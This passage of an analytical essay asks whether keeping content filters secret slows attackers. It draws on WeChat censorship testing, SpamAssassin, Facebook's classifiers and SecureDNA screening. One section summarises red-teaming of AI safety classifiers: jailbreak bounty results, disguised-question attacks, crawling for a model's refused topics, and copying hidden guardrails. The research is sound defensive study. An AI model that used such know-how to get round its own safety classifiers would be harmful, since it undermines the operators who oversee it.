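Knowing what to test is harder with words. WeChat, China's most popular chat app, checks messages on its own servers. *One App, Two Systems* (2016), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes an attempt to find out what WeChat blocks. The group started with 26,821 keywords extracted from other Chinese apps, which, like TOM-Skype, kept their lists inside the program. It set up two accounts with Chinese phone numbers, one with a Canadian number and one with an American number, then sent messages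 from the Chinese accounts and checked whether they arrived.

The researchers needed a second account because WeChat had gradually stopped telling users about blocks. In January 2013, users saw a warning that included the forbidden word. Later that year the warning mentioned only local laws and policies, and by June 2016 neither the sender nor the recipient saw a notice. A lone user might never suspect that his message had disappeared, but two people can still detect the block by comparing their screens, and a tester can do the same with a second account.

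Researchers testing WeChat's filter pasted a few hundred keywords into a message and, if it didn't arrive, tested each half separately. But WeChat also blocked some combinations of keywords that it allowed individually. For example, it blocked a message that contained "June 4", "student" and "democracy movement" anywhere in the text, but let each of them through separately. Pooled keywords could form such combinations by accident, so the researchers wrote a program that divided the sample into groups of at most 100 and split up known combinations.

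In group chats, the researchers found 174 blocked entries, made up of 95 phrases and 79 combinations. In private chats they found only two, both spellings of "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, in June 2016, and neither was still blocked in August. They could infer that WeChat filtered only accounts first registered with a mainland Chinese phone number and that it was stricter in groups. More than half of the entries they had found concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. WeChat blocked only one of the thousands of words about sex, drugs, weapons and gambling in the sample.

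Researchers testing WeChat could not tell how much of its list they had found. Citizen Lab says that such results are only as accurate as the overlap between the sample and what the platform filters. The gap is larger when the platform filters combinations of words. A sample of 26,821 words contains about 3.2 trillion possible sets of three, but 269 messages of up to 100 words each cover only about 43 million of them. The researchers presumably did much better than chance, because related words are likely to be close together in lists taken from other apps. But they would probably have missed a combination of two words that nobody associates with each other.

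The list also changed while researchers were testing it. In August 2016 WeChat blocked a combination of words about a protest against a planned nuclear plant in Lianyungang, but in November it let the same combination through. Someone who tested it only in November would have missed the block.

Testers can partly make up for not seeing the list by choosing better test words. In early 2020 Citizen Lab took its test words from news reports about the coronavirus and found at least 500 combinations blocked on WeChat in about six weeks, according to BuzzFeed News' *China’s Biggest Messaging App Has Been Censoring Coronavirus Content Since January*. That is nearly three times as many as in 2016, although part of the increase may be because WeChat was blocking more.

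Websites were easier to test because a public ranking listed a million of them. Citizen Lab tested them all and found 41 that WeChat's built-in browser blocked only for Chinese accounts. Some sites were blocked on one attempt and accessible on another, possibly because some of WeChat's servers used an older list. The researchers retested the inconsistent sites, and after three rounds further testing would have changed the results very little.

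The tests also showed one way past the word filter. WeChat blocked the phrase "June 4 Memorial", but a message that used "June fourth" and "memorial" in separate parts of a sentence was delivered. A user can discover this by sending a few test messages to a friend, without knowing the other 173 entries.

### What an outsider misses

Rando and colleagues could count 17 stored concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter, so when they had identified 15, they knew two were missing. Citizen Lab had no such count for WeChat's list, so its 174 entries could be most of the list or a small part of it.

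Statisticians have a method for estimating the size of a population they can't count, and it could be applied here. If two people test different samples of words and find $n_1$ and $n_2$ entries, with $m$ in common, the list has roughly

$$\frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

entries. If one finds 100 and the other 80, and they share 40, the estimate is 200. But the formula assumes that the two choose their words independently. In practice both will think of the obvious words first, which makes $m$ too large and the estimate too low. The entries nobody thinks of are also the ones a filter's operator has most hope of keeping secret.

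Large scans are no longer very difficult when the entries are websites. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, describes a test of 9.2 million popular domains. At least 5.8%, more than half a million, were blocked in Spain during football broadcasts. Most were blocked because they shared an IP address with an alleged piracy site, so the scan showed which sites the list affected much better than which sites the operator meant to block.

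Keeping the list on a server also means that outsiders have to keep testing. TOM-Skype sent its list updates to the researchers, but WeChat's testers had to guess each new entry from the news. A filter that changes every day is therefore much harder to follow, at least if it blocks words. For the German domains, a script could detect within a minute that a known entry had been removed, but it could not identify newly added ones.

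The consequences of being detected depend on who is testing. Citizen Lab doesn't mention losing any of its four accounts, and Lina published the results openly. Someone scanning BT's network for illegal images has far more to lose, since the provider may know his name and can report him to the police. The main deterrent for him may be the record his tests leave, provided somebody reads the logs.

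## Experiments on hidden AI classifiers

Companies that run AI chat models can keep a safety classifier on their own servers, as WeChat does with its word list. Such a classifier may score the meaning of a whole exchange, so testing single words against it reveals very little. Researchers have measured how well hidden classifiers resist attack, how many of a model's forbidden topics outsiders can recover, and how closely they can copy a filter they can't see. Most of these researchers wanted to know whether a filter works rather than how much its secrecy contributes.

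### Why testers assume an informed attacker

If a tester fails to get past a filter, the filter may be strong, or the tester may not have known enough about it. Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem in the 2010s. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that most of the recent defences they examined failed against attacks designed for them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advised researchers to test defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and tailors the attack to it.

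Giving testers full information about a filter applies Kerckhoffs's principle, but it doesn't by itself measure how much secrecy helps. If fully informed testers get 10% of their firework listings past a marketplace's classifier, uninformed sellers might get 9% or 1% past it.

Testers of chat models still work in a similar way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite the 2019 paper to support their point that attackers typically find ways round defences that used to work. They recommend regular attacks by people, because developers who rely only on automated tests may end up with a classifier that does well on those tests but badly elsewhere. However, the people they pay to attack their filters use the guarded model through its ordinary API and don't receive the classifier's weights, so the results apply to attackers with considerable but incomplete knowledge.

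### A classifier trained from written rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed figures on a family of filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. The developers start with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known attacks.

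The developers train two classifiers on the results. One checks what the user types. The other scores the model's answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts it off if the score exceeds a threshold.

The constitution is a concept list written in sentences, and it covers harmless subjects as well as harmful ones. One harmless category is the chemistry of fireworks and their colours. Sharma and colleagues say that such categories are essential for limiting false refusals. Anyone who reads the constitution learns which subjects the developers had in mind, but not which wordings the classifier gets wrong, because the developers may not know that themselves. The constitution is easier to revise than a word list. If the developers find a gap, they can change a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier, without collecting and labelling real messages by hand.

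Sharma and colleagues publish one complete set of rules, on chemical weapons, but omit other details of their method "to preserve system security". So Anthropic evidently thought those details deserved more protection than those rules did.

### The first test

The first classifiers that Anthropic opened to paid attackers used a different set of rules, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting the model that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. Someone without scientific training would need reliable answers to many questions to make such a weapon, so getting one answer past the classifiers would be of limited use.

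Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a report. Sharma and colleagues gave participants ten questions to get the system to answer and described its architecture to them. In describing the task, they don't mention showing anyone the rules. Participants therefore knew the subject and the exact targets, but probably had to guess the rules.

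They also got more feedback than a real attacker would. For most of the programme, anyone who submitted a report learned which of its answers had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards, though not the exact scores, and could then try once more. A real attacker without technical training would struggle to tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, or about 26 hours per active person. The estimate has a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours and relies partly on self-reported time. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the normal detail. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

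Some apparent successes owed little to classification errors. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the best-scoring reports mainly exploited the grading, for example with long answers that mentioned many expected terms without giving usable instructions.

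The prototype was also far too strict for everyday use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A filter that strict may be hard to circumvent whether or not attackers know its rules.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on the chemical weapons rules they published. The classifiers reduced the success rate of a set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%. These results are encouraging, but the attacks came from a fixed collection that was not adapted in response to refusals.

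### A week in public

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to beat a version of its classifiers that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the research, reports that 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

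The participants knew at least as much as those in the first test. They had the questions, and the paper with its rules on chemical weapons was already public, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the demonstration used exactly those rules. Participants also learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, Anthropic could have watched for accounts that were repeatedly blocked and fixed weaknesses as people found them.

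This is only weak evidence that publishing the rules made the filter easier to circumvent, even though the earlier test had produced no universal jailbreak. Differences in the classifiers, questions, prizes and speed of feedback may all have affected the results, and the classifiers in the first test were extremely strict. The single success could also be due to chance. The public week accounted for 44% of the hours, so if both systems had been equally hard to beat per hour of effort, there would still have been about a 44% chance that the one universal jailbreak occurred that week.

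### Later versions

Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier that sees only the answer, as in the original design, can miss harmful content when the answer is disguised and makes sense only next to the question. They replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that scores each answer together with the question, then reduced the computation it needed over two further versions.

They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

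| Version | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
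| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The computing cost is relative to the first version. The production version saves so much because its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate classifier. For those cases the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

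Cunningham and colleagues publish this formula, but an attacker who reads it still can't calculate either score for his own message, because one requires the classifier's weights and the other requires access to Claude's internal workings. Kerckhoffs recommended a similar arrangement, a public design with a few well-guarded secrets, although a set of weights is much harder to replace than a key.

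People attacked the production version for about 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The last figures in the table rest on very few successes, however, so the trend is less convincing than it looks. If the production version were as easy to beat as the third version, which came just before it, testers would find 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none nearly half the time. If it were no better than the first version, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that the production version improves on the first, but hardly any evidence that it improves on the third.

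The attackers' skill also mattered. In the third version, nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. An operator that had tested only with the programme's participants would have overestimated its filter.

Disguising a question to get past a filter can also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in the disguised form that two attacks on the older classifiers required. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. A count of successful attacks can therefore exaggerate what the attackers obtained, though Cunningham and colleagues worry that somebody will find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

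None of these tests isolates the effect of secrecy. Anthropic changed the classifier between versions, and in some cases also the questions, the rewards and the model behind the filter. In the later rounds it gave participants more information, including old questions and their grading criteria, and found that this made their work more efficient. But that information was about what counted as success, not about what the filter looked for. The tests do show that a classifier can resist most people who know its subject and general design.

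### Recovering the topics a model refuses

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ask how an outsider could find every topic that a model refuses to discuss. They built an automatic crawler and tested it first on Tulu-3-8B, a small model whose safety training data is public. With 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 31 of 36 forbidden topics.

They then ran it on a Claude Haiku model and three larger models that anyone can download: Llama-3.3-70B and two versions of it that other developers had trained further. The refused topics differed substantially between models. This is a good reason to do such audits, since a user can't assume that two models with similar abilities refuse the same things.

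The 86% figure is hard to apply to a commercial service because, as with WeChat's list, outsiders don't know the total. The crawler also depends on users being able to write the start of the model's reply, which an operator can disallow. The crawler detects refusals whether they come from the model's training or from a separate filter.

Even a complete list of topics would probably not help much with circumvention. The participants in Anthropic's tests knew the topic, chemical weapons, from the start, along with the exact questions. Recovering the list helps less in circumventing this kind of filter than it does with a word list.

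### Copying a hidden filter

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they copied the guardrails (content filters) of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a rule matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees to the services. This doesn't include the cost of the computer they used to train the copies, which had four professional graphics cards.

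Yao and colleagues measured "rule matching" with a multiple-choice test on nine areas of ethics and philosophy, not by comparing the copy's rules with the hidden ones. A copy that agrees with ChatGPT on moral questions may have learned the values behind ChatGPT's filter, or it may have agreed on most of them before training, since many language models learn from similar texts. In either case, a seller couldn't tell from this agreement whether the filter blocks the word "fizzer".

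Yao and colleagues also compared the toxicity of the copies' answers with that of the originals'. On one set of attempted jailbreaks, ChatGPT scored 0.025 and its copy 0.201, about eight times as much, according to one automatic judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap was smaller, at 0.170 against 0.375. On a second set of attacks, also judged by GPT-4o, the copy was slightly less toxic than ChatGPT, at 0.470 against 0.528. The copy is a rough imitation of ChatGPT, since it was much more permissive on one set of attacks but stricter on the other.

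Even a copy that agreed with the original filter on 92% of real decisions would not prove that anyone could get past the original. Suppose a seller writes 1,000 disguised listings for fireworks. The marketplace's filter would block 990 of them and pass 10. His copy of the filter passes 80, but only 5 of those are among the 10. The two filters disagree about 80 listings, the 75 that only the copy passes and the 5 that only the original passes, so they agree on 92%. Yet if he posts a listing that the copy has passed, his chance of success is

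$$\frac{5}{80} \approx 6\%$$

The copy still helps, because without it his chance would be 1%. If the marketplace closes an account after three failures, the copy raises his chance of success per account from 3% to about 18%. He can't tell this from the agreement rate alone, because another copy could agree with the original on 92% of listings and share none of its gaps, while a much worse copy could share the one gap he needs. He has to post listings on the real marketplace and count how many get through. Yao and colleagues argue that a copy would make later jailbreaks easier, but their main experiments measure how well the copy imitates the original, not how often an attack prepared on the copy succeeds against the original.

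It is also somewhat unclear what Yao and colleagues copied. A chat service's refusal may come from the model's training, the operator's standing instructions or a separate filter, and the user often sees much the same message in each case. They trained their copy on the whole system's answers, so it imitates all of these together. The share of refusals from each source can vary a lot. In the automated test by Sharma and colleagues, Claude alone refused 14% of the attacks and the system with classifiers refused over 95%, so most of the refusals came from the classifiers. In a service with a cautious model and a weak filter, a copy would mostly learn to imitate the model's own refusals.

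An operator can isolate the classifier's performance by running it alone on stored conversations. Cunningham and colleagues did this with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, which let them compare several classifiers on the same material. The attackers in those conversations can't react to the classifier, so the test doesn't measure how well it works against attackers who adapt.

### A test that would isolate secrecy

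An operator could isolate the effect of secrecy by giving the concept list or constitution to only one of two groups of attackers. Some theoretical work comes close to this with simulated attackers. Lowd and Meek varied how many words their spammer knew, and Ghalme and colleagues compared a published loan rule with a secret one. People are less predictable than either simulation, and a person who reads a list of rules may notice an omission that no program was written to find.

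For a fair comparison, the operator would randomly divide one pool of attackers into two groups, show the concept list to only one, and give both the same classifier, thresholds, questions, rewards, feedback and account limits. The operator would also have to keep the groups from communicating, since one helpful forum message could spoil the comparison. The list could cover a harmless subject such as fireworks, because developers can write a constitution for any topic. They would then have no reason to withhold anything from the informed group.

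The size of such a test depends on how much difference secrecy makes. Suppose the uninformed group finds 18.7 high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries, the rate for the first version in the table. If the informed group does ten times as well, about a dozen successes in total should be enough to show the difference, which takes around 60,000 queries per group. Anthropic has already run larger tests. If the informed group does only twice as well, the operator needs about 70 successes to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which takes about 1.2 million queries per group. At the pace of the attackers who tested the production version, the two groups together would need some 21,000 hours. The real figure would be higher, because one talented person may account for several successes. An operator could save effort by testing a weaker classifier or by counting how many questions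 each person gets answered.

A fairly small effect could still matter. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model of a weapons project with 50 steps, in which an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. He has a 95% chance of completing a step with a detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one, which averages to 77%. If knowing the rules raised his share of detailed answers to 70%, his average chance per step would rise to 81.5%, and his chance of completing all 50 steps would be about 17 times higher. The model treats the steps as independent, and Sharma and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, since a real attacker can ask again when something goes wrong.

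A third group could receive both the rules and the weights. If that group did far better than the other two, and the group with only the rules did no better than the group with neither, the operator could publish its rules and focus on protecting the weights.

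## Where secrecy has slowed attackers

Spam filtering has accidentally produced something close to that comparison. Each of SpamAssassin's rules looks for a feature of an email, such as a phrase or odd formatting, and anyone can download the whole set. In notes on secrecy for Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, contributor Loren Wilton reports that once somebody had posted a rule's text on the users' mailing list, the rule lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within 16 hours. Within a week it was "virtually useless", while rules that were available for download but had not been posted on the list kept working.

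### A rule posted to a mailing list

Wilton found this "moderately strange", because people could discuss a rule on the same list, and even explain in some detail how it worked, without noticeably affecting how much spam it caught. Only posting the rule's text made it catch less.

If he is right, attention and convenience mattered more to spammers than access. A spammer who downloads the rules has to search a long file for the ones catching his messages. A mailing-list post about one rule shows him the exact pattern to avoid, and that rule is probably being discussed because it is working well at the moment. Wilton also thought new rules might be fairly safe in the developers' code repository, because the average writer of spam tools would find the repository difficult to use.

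The report is informal, though. Wilton doesn't say how many rules he had in mind or how he measured their effectiveness, and he mentions that some rules partly recovered a few months later and that in rare cases posting had no effect. He also doesn't compare the posted rules with similar ones that nobody posted. People are probably most likely to post a rule while a wave of spam is at its height, and waves end by themselves. According to the plan in Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin Rules Project*, rules lost their effectiveness too quickly while they waited for the next release, so some decline was evidently normal. If an unposted rule would have fallen from 100% to 50% effectiveness in the same 16 hours, posting explains only the further fall to 20%.

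Justin Mason, another SpamAssassin developer, tracked one rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), a post on his site jmason.ie. The rule matched a formatting quirk that appeared in about 17.5% of the spam in the developers' collection and in none of the legitimate mail. The developers added it to their public code repository in May 2004 and released it to users that September. It stayed about as effective for the first four months, declined a little after the release, and was still catching a good share of spam in May 2005.

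Mason chose this rule to show that some very successful rules can last, so it probably isn't typical. It also targeted how a spam program builds its messages, which most spammers can't change until the program's maker releases a new version, whereas a phrase is much easier to change. Mason tracked the rule through its publication in the code repository and in a release. Wilton thought these kinds of publication did little harm, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict.

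### Mason's case for openness

Mason agreed with Wilton that publishing rules caused a problem, but he thought an open-source project could do nothing about it and gained a lot in return. He made an exception for information that had to stay secret to secure a conviction, because convicting a major spammer or spam software maker could achieve more than anything else. He saw little point in secrecy that would only improve filtering at a few sites for a few months.

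Part of his argument is that spammers may change their methods anyway. In 2002 and 2003 they began adding random text to defeat filters that recognise many copies of the same email. The SpamAssassin developers assumed that open-source filters had provoked this. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, they later read in a spam program's documentation that the random text was instead meant to get past a similar system that the internet provider AOL had kept secret. Spammers had apparently worked out AOL's system by trial and error, possibly by sending altered messages to their own test accounts. The effort was worthwhile because AOL had many customers.

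Mason also argues that publication hinders attackers, because the maker of a spam program has to rewrite it, customers get annoyed, and many spammers use pirated copies that they can't update. Openness also brings in help. After giving a talk at a hacker conference in San Diego, Mason found that quite a few people were already studying spam on their own without sharing what they learned.

Mason considered fast updates the key to making openness work. Suppose a rule catches all of a certain kind of spam for 16 hours after publication and 20% from then on. If the developers replace it once a month, it catches about 22% on average. If they replace it every day, the average is 73%. Writing a good new rule every day is a lot of work, but an automatic update program like the one SpamAssassin was planning can deliver it to every user at once. Even so, Mason withheld some techniques, which he mentioned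 at the end of his defence of openness with the words "but let's not talk about them here".

### Attacks that followed an announcement

The case of Rosetta, a Facebook tool that reads the text in images, also suggests that publicity can prompt attacks. Facebook ran Rosetta on a billion public images and videos a day, partly to find hate speech and hoaxes. WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI* reports that about a week after Facebook described the tool, and after the anonymous leader of the QAnon conspiracy theory linked to news articles about it, QAnon followers started making memes with distorted text. Until then, they "ostensibly weren't trying to get around it".

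It isn't clear whether any of the memes fooled Rosetta, or whether their makers seriously tested them. The articles also contained little that an attacker could use. Once people know that software reads the words in their images, making the words harder to read is the obvious thing to try. Facebook could probably have prevented these attempts only by hiding that it read text in images.

Tarleton Gillespie, who has written a book about content moderation, told WIRED that openness was still worth the risk. He argued that attacks show designers where a system is weak, and that a system nobody challenges may not be adequately tested until the moment it matters most. Openness helps in this way if the operator notices the attacks and can respond to them. The QAnon followers' attacks were easy to notice because many of their altered memes turned up on 8chan, a public forum. Designers learn much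 less from an attacker who finds a working method and keeps quiet about it. Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that retraining a model to correct such mistakes takes anywhere from a few minutes to a few weeks, but would likely start an arms race.

### Signals that attackers can't easily change

A filter can also look for things that attackers would struggle to change even if they knew about them. Facebook's Deep Entity Classification (DEC) finds abusive accounts, including fake and hijacked ones, by looking at the people, groups and devices connected to them. MIT Technology Review describes DEC as a late check on accounts that have already got past simpler rules and models and become active.

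*Deep Entity Classification* (DEC; Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes direct features from deep ones. The number of friend requests an account sends is a direct feature, which its owner can change at will. The average number sent by the account's friends is a deep feature, and to change that he would have to control the friends. DEC calculates more than 20,000 deep features for each account and ignores the account's direct features. The attacker also can't observe many of these deep features, and he doesn't know how a similar group of genuine users would behave. If an account has a great many connections, DEC draws a new random sample of them for each check. Facebook does this to save computing power, but it presumably also makes the result harder to predict.

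Xu and colleagues tested DEC on 30,000 abusive and 30,000 genuine accounts that had already passed several earlier checks. With the threshold set so that 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, DEC caught half of the abusive ones. A conventional model that used only direct features could not reach that accuracy among flagged accounts at any threshold.

They then measured the live system for a month by having people label 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day. On average, 3.8% of accounts on Facebook were abusive, and they estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without DEC. That 27% reduction is somewhat larger than the 20% that VentureBeat (2019) had reported. Throughout the month, at least 97% of the accounts that DEC flagged were abusive. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that DEC had helped Facebook block more than 900 million fake accounts in two years.

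Attackers didn't seem to adapt to DEC. They had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier detection systems within hours, but Xu and colleagues saw no decline in DEC's performance during the month and knew of no reports of adaptation since its launch. However, a month is short, and most of the researchers worked for Facebook. Secrecy may also have contributed, because Facebook first described DEC in October 2019, about two years after deploying it, according to VentureBeat.

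The researchers credit the deep features instead, and they were confident enough to publish examples of them along with the model's structure. Muffett wanted companies to keep such signals secret, but DEC suggests that some can still work after being described at least in general terms, as long as the operator keeps the underlying data and the trained model secret.

### Slowing down what attackers learn

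A concept list is a poor secret to rely on because the operator can't replace the concepts once attackers learn them. The operator can instead keep secret a smaller part of the filter that can be changed, such as the current week's rules or the choice of which signs to check. The operator can also limit what attackers learn from each attempt.

Xu and colleagues sometimes wait before acting on a random group of flagged accounts, so that they can check whether the accounts really are abusive and measure the classifier's accuracy. The delay also means that an attacker takes longer to find out that the classifier has caught him. Facebook doesn't do this for every type of abuse, because the abuse continues during the delay.

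If the marketplace waits a week before removing each listing, the fireworks seller's forty attempts take forty weeks instead of three hours. He can avoid most of the delay by posting forty different wordings at once and seeing which are still there a week later.

Account sanctions make this harder. If he posts all forty from one account and the marketplace closes it, all the listings disappear and he can't tell which ones the filter recognised. If he posts each from a separate account, he can tell, but he loses nearly all the accounts. Clayton's proposal to disconnect customers who scanned BT's filter would likewise have made information harder to obtain. AOL apparently did too little to prevent such testing, if spammers could keep experimenting with test accounts.

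### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can buy DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, written in four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks. The company can check the order against a list of dangerous sequences, much as an internet provider checks a web address. SecureDNA, a free system for screening these orders, chooses at random what to look for, uses a secret key and limits queries. Biologists and cryptographers from several countries developed it.

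MIT Media Lab's *Secure DNA* points out that adding a newly discovered threat to a public list would show malicious people what to make. Hiding which parts of a sequence a filter checks also makes evasion harder.

SecureDNA's database contains short pieces picked at random from the parts that a virus or toxin can't do without, along with a random number of variants that software predicts would still work. The designers leave out any piece that also occurs in harmless DNA. An attacker doesn't know which pieces are in the database or how much he would have to alter them to avoid a match, so he would have to make many changes throughout the sequence, and these would probably stop it from working.

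A copied computer program shows how much this kind of secrecy can add. Suppose the marketplace wants to stop sellers from offering copies of a program that is 100 lines long, and its filter looks for ten of those lines and close variants of them. Each line that a seller rewrites has a 5% chance of breaking the program. If he knows which ten lines the filter checks, he rewrites only those, and his chance of ending up with a working program is

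$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

If he doesn't know, he has to rewrite all 100 lines, and his chance is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$$

Secrecy makes a hundredfold difference here because every unnecessary change risks breaking the attacker's program. The difference shrinks if he can easily test and repair the program. The fireworks seller doesn't face this risk, since he can reword his whole listing without affecting the fireworks.

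A random choice of pieces is also easier to replace than a word list. If the chosen pieces leaked, the designers could in principle pick others from the same sequence, provided those are also essential and absent from harmless DNA.

### Matching without revealing the list

An ordinary hash would not protect such short pieces from a dictionary attack, just as it did not protect Copilot's words. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a hash that also depends on a secret key. The DNA company doesn't have the key, so it needs help from key servers to hash each piece of an order. It then sends the hashes to a database, which checks them against the hashed list and reports any matches.

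The key servers process only as many requests as genuine DNA production could need, so testing every possible piece of DNA is impractical. Someone who stole the hashed database would still need the key servers to test guesses against it, whereas the hacker who recovered the BPjM's list could test guesses without such a server.

Customers' orders may contain trade secrets, so the company disguises each piece before sending it to the key servers. A toy version with small numbers shows how a server can apply its key to something it can't see. Say the number that represents the piece is 3. The company picks a random number, 2, and sends $3^2 = 9$. The server's key is 5, so it returns $9^5 = 59{,}049$. The company reverses its own step by taking the square root:

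$$\sqrt{(3^2)^5} = 3^5 = 243$$

The company now has the piece's keyed hash, 243, without having seen the server's 5 or revealed its own 3. With numbers this small, either side could work out what the other is hiding, so real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that is very hard to reverse.

Baum and colleagues also split the key among several servers. With five servers, for example, any three can do the calculation together, but the shares on any two reveal nothing about the key. The servers renew their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so an attacker has to break into three of them between renewals. Each DNA company and DNA-making machine has its own certificate, and the system counts the matches under each certificate, which can reveal a dictionary attack.

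The design largely follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the code is public except for the part that generates the database.

### How well SecureDNA has done in tests

Gretton, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening*, tested the selection method on M13, a virus that infects bacteria. They protected nine short pieces of it, let a team of attackers make up to 21,000 attempts on each piece, and measured how well the altered viruses worked. They estimate from the results that a database for regulated pathogens would block 99.999% of the attacks that would otherwise produce something functional.

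This estimate extrapolates from one virus to many others. The attackers also aimed at the protected pieces, so the experiment seems mainly to test how well the stored variants cover possible changes. Attackers who didn't know where those pieces were would presumably do worse, but Gretton and colleagues' figure doesn't measure how much worse.

Baum and colleagues ran the complete system on more than 150,000 past orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China, totaling 67 million letters of DNA. It would have refused 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to something on the list. Companies are unlikely to keep using a filter that blocks ordinary research, so a low rate of false alarms matters, but it doesn't show how much secrecy slows attackers.

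At that stage, the database contained only publicly known hazards. When the system refused an order, it showed the user which pieces had matched. This helps an honest researcher understand the refusal, but it also reveals part of the random choice that makes evasion difficult. Any operator that explains a refusal in full detail reveals some of its detection targets.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) later found a flaw in the protection of the list. Their paper, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, is an outside study of an earlier version, based partly on its source code. They didn't break the cryptography, but the servers couldn't reliably verify who was contacting them. If a company connected to a corrupt server, an attacker could get around the query limits that keep the list secret. Version 1.1.0 fixes this. MIT Media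 Lab had recommended publishing the code and offering prizes for flaws before trusting the system with sensitive data. The analysis supports that advice, since the researchers could find the flaw without knowing the list.

Secrecy doesn't help with dangerous sequences that the list fails to cover. Baum and colleagues expect that AI protein-design tools will gradually make screening less effective. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs that had recently been updated to detect dangerous proteins redesigned by AI. When tested on fragments of such proteins, two programs reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters, and further upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considers new methods urgent.

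Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) also want to hide which DNA companies have weak screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they call this "strategic ambiguity" and make it a goal for 2030, along with getting more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers. Secrecy helps much more when most companies screen properly, because someone who can't tell them apart will probably be refused before finding a weak one, having already given a name and a delivery address.

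### Conditions that recur

Where secrecy seems to have helped, attackers usually had to do more than look something up. SpamAssassin's rules stayed effective longer when spammers had to search for the relevant rule, and QAnon's followers did not try to evade Rosetta until someone drew their attention to it. This protection can end in a day, and it is weakest for a filter that is as attractive a target as AOL's.

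Protection lasted longer when operators made attempts slow, costly or uninformative, as SecureDNA's query limits do by design. This requires the operator to run at least part of the filter on its own servers. Replacing the secret also helps, but only if attackers can't read each new version as soon as it arrives, as the researchers who studied TOM-Skype could.

Attackers also had trouble when they couldn't change everything that might have given them away. An owner of fake accounts can't control the behaviour of thousands of strangers, and someone who alters every part of a virus is likely to break it. Filters for ordinary language rarely have this advantage. The marketplace can change its rules every night, delay its refusals and close accounts, but sellers can still reword a listing with almost no effort.

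Only Wilton compared results when attackers could and couldn't see a rule, and his comparison was informal. The DEC and SecureDNA studies are much more careful, but they measured how well the filters worked, not how much worse the filters would have worked if their secrets had been public.

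## What secrecy costs and what is disclosed

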